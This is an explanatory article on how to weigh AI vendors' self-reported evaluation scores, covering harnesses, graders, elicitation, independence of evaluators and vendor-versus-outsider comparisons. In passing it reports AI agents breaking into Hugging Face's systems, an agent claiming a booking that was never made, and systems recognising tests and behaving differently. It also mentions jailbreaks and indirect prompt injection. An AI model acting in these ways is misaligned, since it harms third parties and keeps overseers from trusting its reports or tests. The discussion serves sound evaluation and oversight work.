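# How to judge a vendor's own score on a published AI evaluation

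## What a vendor's own score is made of

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to decide whether the output was good enough. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a similar definition. Researchers, institutes and companies have made many such tests public, with their tasks, instructions, number of runs, grading rules and scoring formula. A public test procedure like this is a published methodology. Anyone with access to a system can run the test, including the company selling the system. When a vendor runs it on its own product, that is an internal evaluation, also called a "first-party evaluation" or "self-evaluation". The public usually sees only a line about it in a launch post, such as "97 out of 100" or "zero failures in 400 trials".

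In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where companies establish what a model can do. They collected the benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed set of questions) that 11 large AI companies highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one company's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A buyer who wants to compare two products by their announced scores will often find no test that both vendors reported.

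### From methodology to headline number

The headline number comes at the end of a chain of steps, and somebody makes choices at each of them.

A vendor's score starts with scenarios, which are distinct test situations or questions, such as a multiple-choice physics problem or a simulated customer who is angry about a refund. Anthropic's guide calls a scenario a task, while NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, calls it a test item. A methodology fixes a list of scenarios, but the evaluator may not run them all. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, attributes the gap to infrastructure problems.

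The next component is the harness, the software that presents each scenario to the system, gives it tools and collects its answers. Anthropic's guide distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the test from end to end, from an agent harness or scaffold, which lets a model take actions such as searching files or running code. It also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

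A vendor's score applies to an exact model version with its settings, tools and safeguards, and a customer may well buy a different combination. Even the interface used to reach the model can matter. On tau-bench, a test built on simulated customer service, the developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Some of these differences come from elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a system's best performance. A vendor knows its own model and can usually elicit more from it than an outsider could. That isn't cheating, but a high score after months of tuning doesn't show that the system would score as well out of the box, so NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they threw away.

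A trial is one run of one scenario, from start to graded outcome. AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so evaluators often run each scenario several times. "400 trials" could therefore mean 400 scenarios run once each or 40 scenarios run ten times each. A buyer can learn less from the second design about how the system handles scenarios that weren't tested.

Then a grader decides whether each trial passed. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and Anthropic describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a correct answer that arrives in an unexpected form. AI models can grade open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. The result also depends on what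 the grader checks. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the conversation could pass that trial, while one that checks the database would fail it.

The evaluator also chooses how to combine the grades into a raw result. In an example from Anthropic, a system succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. All three percentages describe the same system, so readers can't interpret the one in an announcement without knowing the rule behind it. Some methodologies then turn the raw result into a normalised score by rescaling it between chosen reference points, such as a baseline and a maximum. A normalised score of 97 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system succeeded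 in 97% of tasks or trials.

### Why vendors run public tests themselves

A vendor has the model before anyone else does and can test it immediately, while outsiders have to wait for access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some external testers now get days with a model before its release where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. This access depends on the companies' goodwill, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' good side.

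Money is the other practical reason. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a single pass over nine models and nine benchmarks. Eight passes, which the article describes as statistically credible, would cost roughly $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise finds that newer tests with long inputs or agents are becoming too expensive for academic and independent groups. For a company that has spent $50 million or more training a model, $320,000 is less than 1% of that amount. On the most demanding tests, the vendor may therefore be the only party able to afford a good measurement of its own product.

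Developers have to test as they build, so none of this makes an internal evaluation suspect in itself. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The trouble starts when companies decide what to announce. From their 2025 collection, Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight serve less as standard measuring tools than as flexible ways to tell a story that positions a product in the market. They also observe, especially awkwardly for buyers, that different companies present the same benchmark as proof of different abilities, depending on the story each is telling.

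### What the methodology's name adds

A score on a well-known methodology deserves somewhat more trust than a score on a test the vendor made up, because the public can read the questions and rules, and the vendor did not design them around its product. But a methodology's reputation comes from the care its authors took with the test. They usually had no part in the vendor's run and may not know it took place.

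They may not even recognise the procedure. GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest of these tests, with 198 science questions and four possible answers to each. It came with code for running it, but according to Epoch AI, evaluators no longer use that code and write their own versions instead. Epoch AI compared four public versions and found that they differed in the wording of the instructions and in the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The default was 0 in one version, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. People report results from all four as GPQA Diamond scores.

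Some test owners publicly distinguish the scores they have verified from self-reported ones. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists outside submissions on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with a warning that it cannot verify the authenticity of self-reported scores. It counts a score as verified only if the score comes from its own process, run on a hidden test set. This is a held-out test, meaning that the vendor has not seen the material and could not have trained or tuned on it. If a methodology has no comparable verification, readers have only its name to go on when they judge a vendor's score.

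It helps to label the score with who produced it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluation results, marks a score as first-party-only if every report of it comes from the model's developer. In an independent evaluation, the vendor does not control the design, running or publication. A commissioned evaluation, by an outside body that the vendor chose and paid, falls between the two. *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats these as points on a spectrum of independence.

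### Three claims behind one number

Even if the vendor is honest and the arithmetic is right, people can use the same score to support three different claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is "this run gave this result". On some date, a particular version of the system went through a particular set of scenarios, and a particular grader passed a certain number of the trials. Good records can settle this claim because it is only about the past. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the system's behaviour and of any AI grader's verdicts, together with the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. A vendor with such records can prove the claim to anyone it allows to see them. There is also some reason to trust claims of this kind, since Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA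 Diamond match those from independent runs. But GPQA Diamond is a short multiple-choice test with an answer key, so this is weak evidence about reported scores on long agent tasks that an AI model grades.

"The system behaves this way on this test" is a larger claim, because it generalizes from one past run to runs nobody has made. When Epoch AI tried different instructions and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. One evaluator could truthfully report 74% and another 80%, and neither figure would be a fixed property of the model. To support this second claim, a vendor needs enough trials, a run that followed the methodology, and correct grading.

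The phrase "this test" is also ambiguous. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who read a score probably want generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample of those that could have been written. If the test questions, or descriptions of them, were in the system's training data, a problem known as contamination, the system may also do better on them than it would on new ones.

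The third claim, "the system is safe or capable in use", is the one buyers and regulators care about. Judging it means examining the test itself. NAAIMES distinguishes construct validity (whether the evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones). A faithful, well-graded run with thousands of trials could still lack either. Anthropic describes a case in which its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task. The model failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, but either way the grade was a poor guide to how useful the answer was.

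Safety claims are also difficult to judge because a system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. NAAIMES warns that a system can have this awareness without putting it into words, so a clean transcript does not rule it out. NAAIMES covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out adversarial attacks on safeguards, studies of how likely a system is to behave in certain ways, and measurements of how much a system helps a person carry out a task. A claim that a system is safe in use would rely on these kinds of evidence, and a vendor with an excellent automated score may have none of them.

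### An invented claim, with its numbers

The arithmetic from here on uses an example in which the vendor, the methodology and all the figures are invented. The vendor's launch post reads, "97/100 on the published methodology, with zero critical failures in 400 trials."

| | The methodology prescribes | The vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 60 | 40 (dropped 20 as "not applicable") |
| Runs of each scenario | 5 | 10 |
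| Trials in total | 300 | 400 |
| Grading | Human-checked | By the vendor's own AI model |

The AI grader marked 352 of the 400 trials as meeting the full rubric, the written list of criteria for a good response, which gives a raw result of 88%. The other 48 fell short in some way, but the grader marked none of them as a critical failure. The 97 is a normalised score, which the vendor got by rescaling.

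The launch post gives the 97, the zero and the 400. It does not mention the 88%, the 20 missing scenarios or the identity of the grader, so a reader would have to ask for them. The second half of the sentence, on its narrowest reading, means that the vendor's own AI model found no critical failure in these 400 trials. A more generous reader takes it to mean that the product does not fail critically on any of the methodology's 60 scenarios. A hospital considering buying the product needs to know whether it will fail critically with patients.

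## Who ran the test, and what independence adds

A hospital that reads the invented launch post could ask the vendor about the 20 missing scenarios and the grader, but it would then depend on the vendor for the answers as well as the score. This is why buyers like to see an outsider involved. An outsider can control one part of a test while the vendor controls the rest, so asking who controlled each part is more useful than treating "independently tested" as a yes-or-no question, as buyers tend to do.

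### Six questions about independence

The first consideration is who chose the test, because a vendor can pick one on which it expects to do well. A vendor can also be involved in a test that somebody else runs. Epoch AI independently runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but OpenAI commissioned the test and owns its content, as the technology site Digitpatrox notes.

The next thing to check is who controlled the run, including how long it lasted. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio got four days and narrowed its assessment. Outside evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for them. SecureBio ran its own tests, but OpenAI's timetable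 limited which ones it could run.

The people who run a test may not be the ones who grade it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes such a split at Google DeepMind in 2025. Outside testers of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model chose their own methods and handed over their data. Google DeepMind's staff then reviewed the model's outputs, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports.

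Google DeepMind also paid those testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways money can bias an assessor. The assessor may rely on repeat contracts from one company, or its staff may own shares in that company or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives pushed findings toward what management wanted. This can happen without fraud, because the incentives give an auditor a reason to let doubtful cases pass.

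An AI company may also have the power to stop or edit what an outside evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on which parts of outside reports appear in its system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Where a company has this power, readers can't know how many reports were withheld, and that should affect how they treat the published ones.

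Finally, it matters whether the test items were held out, because even a neutral tester will report an inflated score if the system trained on the questions. ARC Prize's hidden test set protects against this, but having an outsider run a public test does not.

Competitors are unusual testers because they have a reason to find fault. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. An agent built on Claude played users in invented situations, such as someone asking for help with a crime. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was judging. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns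 and 250 of 80 turns.

Anthropic used its own AI model to grade models from its rival, OpenAI. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, though such a test might be expected to favor the company running it. It did find that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse.

OpenAI's half of the exercise shows how a company's own test can put its models at a disadvantage. Its testers wrote the prompts for one test by attacking particular OpenAI models until something worked, then reused them on Claude (OpenAI, 2025). The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. On one test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both companies warned against precise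 comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better. The exercise provides good evidence that certain bad behaviours exist, but much weaker evidence about which company's models are safer.

| | Internal | Commissioned | Competitor-run (2025 exercise) | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Vendor | Vendor and evaluator, by agreement | Competitor | Evaluator |
| Who controlled the run? | Vendor | Evaluator, within the time and access that the vendor grants | Competitor, after the developer relaxed some filters | Evaluator |
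| Who graded? | Vendor | Evaluator, or sometimes the vendor | Competitor | Evaluator |
| Who paid? | Vendor | Vendor | The two companies | Evaluator, donors or a government |
| Who could stop or edit publication? | Vendor | Often the vendor | Competitor, though Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results first | Evaluator |
| Were the items held out? | Only if an outsider keeps them | Possibly | Probably, for in-house material | Depends on the test |

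The invented vendor falls in the first column on every row. Outsiders wrote the scenarios, but the vendor chose which 40 to run, and it could have trained on the scenarios because they are public.

The hospital may not need a whole new evaluation, though. If the vendor kept its transcripts, an outsider could check the grading by rereading all 400, or a random sample, without paying to run the system again. An outsider could also deal with the selection by running the 20 missing scenarios. Both steps would be much cheaper than starting over.

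### Vendors that call themselves independent

The word "independent" also appears on internal evaluations. In December 2025, Sup AI announced a score of 52.15% on Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of 2,500 questions written by experts. The company's product sends each question to several other companies' models and combines their answers. In its press release, Sup AI (2025) called the result "an independent evaluation conducted by Sup AI".

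The phrase comes from a disclosure that the test's creators had not endorsed or validated the result. A charitable reader could take it to mean "independent of the people who made the test", but most buyers would think it meant independent of the vendor, which is false.

Sup AI chose the test, ran a random 1,369 of the 2,500 questions and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge. It also published scores for competing models, including GPT-5.1, and gave every system extra help, such as web search and second attempts at low-confidence answers. As Sup AI acknowledges, these settings raise scores above published ones, so the 52.15% isn't comparable with results from ordinary runs.

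Sup AI did, however, publish its code, the systems' answers, the judge's verdicts and the result for every question. That counts in its favour because, as NPR reports, companies' system cards can give little detail about how they reached their results. Outsiders can check Sup AI's work, although publishing records doesn't make a test independent. A vendor's score with such records may be more useful to a buyer than an outsider's score without them.

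### How far vendors' scores and outside scores differ

Outside runs of a test can help show whether vendors inflate their scores, because inflated scores should be higher than the outside results. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the differences are small. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the announced score with its own. Six of the announced scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by between 0.4 points (Qwen 3) and 2.8 points (Llama 4 Maverick). DeepSeek's was 0.2 points lower and Mistral's was 2.7 points lower. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

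Epoch AI's standard errors in this comparison ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so an announced score had to be about 4 to 6 points off to count as significantly different. A vendor that always added a point or two would have passed. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven announced scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Seven coin flips give six or more heads about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that announced scores run slightly high.

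The tilt could also be innocent, because ordinary choices about instructions can change a score by more than 1.1 points, the average excess across those seven models. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an older example from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% when it reasoned step by step and 87.2% under the method used for the models it was compared with.

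*Close, But How Close?*, a larger study, compared developers' scores with outsiders' scores on more than one test. Its methodology page, *How We Built This*, describes a search through 7,699 scores in three databases, up to March 2026, for pairs in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. An AI model helped match the names, and the study then sorted the pairs by how closely the model version, benchmark version and test method agreed. On average, the developers' scores were about 0.2 percentage points higher than the outsiders'.

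That average is only partly reassuring, because one vendor's exaggeration and another's understatement would cancel out. The project also excluded pairs with unusually large gaps to keep data-entry errors from distorting the result, but a gross exaggeration would produce the same kind of gap. Its own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary thresholds for these outliers. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data to compare. The method also can't detect training on test questions, because that raises both the vendor's score and the outsider's.

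LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It compares vendors' coding scores for 49 models with other evidence, including users' votes, and finds a correlation of 0.79. But a correlation mostly measures how similar the rankings are, and it would still be 0.79 if every vendor had added ten points to each of its scores.

When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, while the next-best model managed about 2%. The 25% figure was probably the most o3 could reach, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. In Epoch AI's later results, reported by Digitpatrox, the best model scored between 15% and 19%, and o3 came third. OpenAI's research chief had said at the launch that the company's figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing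 on each question. The claim may well have been true of that configuration, but customers who expected the same score from the o3 they could use would have been disappointed.

On GPQA Diamond, an evaluator can vary little beyond the instructions and a few settings. FrontierMath leaves more room, since a model can spend far longer on a hard problem. Long agent tasks add tools, time limits and often a judgement about whether the result was good enough. The agreement on GPQA Diamond therefore gives little reason to trust the score from the invented vendor, which dropped a third of the scenarios and used its own AI model to apply a rubric.

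The favourable evidence is also subject to selection, because a comparison needs a test that outsiders run too. Most of the benchmarks in the matched-pairs project had scores from only one source, so they could not be compared. Vendors know that somebody will check their scores on tests that outsiders also run, which makes exaggeration easiest to catch there. The evidence may not carry over to tests that only the vendor runs.

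A vendor can also revise a figure on its own. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that within hours OpenAI had changed the rate to 2%, and an older model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may be right, but OpenAI was readers' only source for both sets of figures.

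### When a low score is the flattering one

Vendors want high scores on ordinary capability tests, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, a low score is more convenient because it supports releasing the model with fewer safeguards. A vendor can get a low score without cheating through weak elicitation, which makes the model look safer than it is. For example, it can leave out a useful tool, allow only one attempt or stop looking for better instructions.

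*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, collects examples. The best known concerns RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research and engineering tasks. On part of it, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the Claude model known as Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for that model and ten times the difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

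Anthropic did say that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he doesn't claim to know. His other cases also suggest that weak testing methods lowered vendors' scores. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set of tasks the score rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on an AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. He chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was.

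Those numbers are from 2025, and METR's access has changed since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. The team is better placed than before to notice a weak internal test, but the new access doesn't show whether Anthropic's own elicitation has improved.

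The invented launch post contains one claim of each kind. The vendor wants a high score, so a buyer should ask whether it tuned the system for the test behind the 97. It also wants few critical failures, so the buyer should ask how hard it tried to cause one.

### What only an insider can test

Outside tests are not always better, because a vendor has complete logs, including the model's private reasoning, and can rerun a test as soon as something looks odd. Outsiders often have to wait. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

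A vendor can also test versions never released to the public, such as a model without safety training or with its filters turned off. These are the right versions for finding out what a model could do if someone broke its safeguards. Outsiders need the vendor's permission to test them, and vendors differ in how much access they allow. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had given some outside testers models without safety training, while Google DeepMind gave testers at most ordinary access with the filters off. In the 2025 exchange with OpenAI, Bowman and colleagues had to leave out every test that needed a model's private reasoning.

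Then there is the cost of computing, which a vendor can absorb far more easily than a nonprofit can.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers did. But only developers could report with authority on where the training data came from, what the model cost or who moderated its content. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped sell the product or a rule required it.

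### What gets in an outsider's way

Safeguards can make it unclear what an outsider has tested. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, was the public version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5, that outsiders could not evaluate. Filters screened each request for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that testers using the programming interface got a refusal when a request was blocked, while in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In Anthropic's coding tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch.

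The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but it scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the handling of refusals made little difference (75.14% against 74.92%).

Both GPQA figures are correct. The higher one is for a mixture of two models, and the lower one is for Fable 5 alone with its filters on. A law firm could probably ignore the difference, but it matters to a hospital because Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. An internal score with the filters off wouldn't help the hospital, since it couldn't buy that version.

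Fable 5 also created a problem for held-out tests, because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to run its verified test on those terms, since doing so would have given Anthropic its hidden questions. A buyer would have found no ARC Prize score for Fable 5, but the reason was unrelated to the model's ability.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can nearly dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

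Publication rights were still under negotiation in October 2026. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought strict editorial control over evaluators placed inside the companies. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic has since set up three levels of outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and a statement that an outside evaluator tested a model could refer to any of them. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs permission to publish, while evaluators at the middle level do not. METR, at the top, can also publish without approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data.

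An evaluator that is free to publish may still hold back. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Reuters reports that they also acknowledged worrying about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted and edited the report. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it says that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Other evaluators with the same access presumably feel the same pressure.

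The conflict is easier to see when the vendor pays the evaluator directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work itself, although Anthropic says that pooled or government money should take over in the long term. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence, including that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems to fail that condition. Its evaluators may do excellent work, but a reader would still want someone else to reach the same findings.

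Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, has tried to separate its public work from its paid work. In December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI labs, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models appear in the tracker.

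The first results don't suggest that NVIDIA got special treatment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that an NVIDIA model was the most vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. Attacks on it had a 94.3% chance of succeeding, compared with 2.3% for the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But that benchmark is not one of the 12 that NVIDIA helped to develop, so NVIDIA's scores on those 12 are a better check for a buyer worried about the partnership.

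## Checking the vendor's run against the published method

The hospital can compare the published methodology line by line with whatever the vendor has disclosed about its run, without hiring anyone. Some differences will be harmless, but others are so large that the vendor has run a different test under the same name.

Seven items cover most of what can differ before grading starts (the choice of grader matters too, but it raises problems of its own).

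| Item | What a departure can do to the score | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the task set | Raises it if the answers are public; moves it either way if versions differ in difficulty | Version number and list of task identifiers |
| Scenarios run and left out | Raises it if the missing ones were hard | List of exclusions, with reasons and the date of the decision |
| Instructions to the system | Raises it if they contain hints | Full text of the instructions |
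| Tools and harness | Usually raises it if the vendor tuned them; lowers it if they suit the system badly | Harness code and configuration |
| Time and token budget | Raises it if larger; lowers it if limits cut answers off | Configuration, plus the usage recorded in the logs |
| Attempts per task | Raises it if only the best attempt counts; no steady effect if the vendor averages them | Log of every run, including abandoned ones |
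| Exact system, including safeguards | Active safeguards lower harmful behaviour, and also lower ability on topics they block | Model identifier, settings and a record of active filters |

Where the vendor hasn't released the document in the last column, the buyer should write "unknown", not "same". With only the launch post, the hospital would have to write "unknown" in all seven rows. It could still tell that something had changed, because the methodology prescribes 300 trials and the vendor reports 400.

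### Missing tasks and public tasks

OpenAI announced that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. OpenAI discloses in a note in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* that the score omits 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not reliably pass on the company's infrastructure. The omission is reasonable, because a model's failure on a problem isn't evidence about the model if even a correct fix fails on the same machines.

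The omission still leaves GPT-5's score on the full set uncertain, but a reader can calculate the range. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 problems it attempted. If it had failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 357/500, or 71.4%. If it had solved them all, the score would be 380/500, or 76.0%. OpenAI's comparison with o3, which scored 69.1%, is probably fair because OpenAI also tested o3 on 477 problems. But a rival that scored 73% on all 500 could be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

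Excluding some SWE-bench Verified problems from a run was common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the faults and used all 500 for later releases, and that Epoch AI runs 484. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, partly because it contains errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI selected the 500 problems, could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. OpenAI created the Verified set to deal with such faults but acknowledges that some issues remain.

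The gap between the two extremes always equals the share of tasks left out. It was 4.6 percentage points for GPT-5 and is 33 for the invented vendor, which left out 20 of 60 scenarios. A vendor that lists the broken tasks after reading the system's answers can also choose them to raise the score, which it can't do if it makes the list before the system runs.

The check should also cover which version of the task set the vendor used, because many tests have a public part and a hidden part. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize released the program to show how little a perfect public score can mean.

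It isn't obvious whether to adjust a public score up or down for difficulty, because descriptions of the public games conflict. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they are easier than the hidden ones. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder and expects scores to be higher on the semi-private set, the hidden set it uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper's older description better.

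### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games and published two results on the day OpenAI launched the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises long conversations so that the model can continue, which is called compaction.

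OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, explains why these features matter so much. It describes how GPT-5.6 Sol struggled under the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

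OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex use these settings, so a test without them measures a different setup from the one customers get. ARC Prize wants a shared interface because it allows a fair comparison across companies, and it believes a future general intelligence should cope with a minimal one. I find it hard to fault either position. A business that will run Astra with OpenAI's memory features should care more about the 99.9%, but one choosing between Astra and another company's model should start from the 62.7%.

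Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

Other tests also show harness effects, though not always in the vendor's favour. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields. Kimi K2.7 scored 19.72 out of 100 in Kimi Code, the harness that shares its name, and 27.34 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The newer Kimi K3 scored about the same in both, at 36.22 and 37.09. A buyer therefore can't correct one model's score by subtracting the effect measured on another.

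ASI-Bench also provides a rare measurement of how instructions affect scores, because each project comes with four versions of them. Scores averaged 50.91 when the instructions explained the whole method, 29.10 when they only named the method, 26.62 when they gave just the goal and the data, and 26.99 when they added distracting information to the goal and data. A vendor that added a worked-out procedure to its instructions could nearly double its score without changing the tasks.

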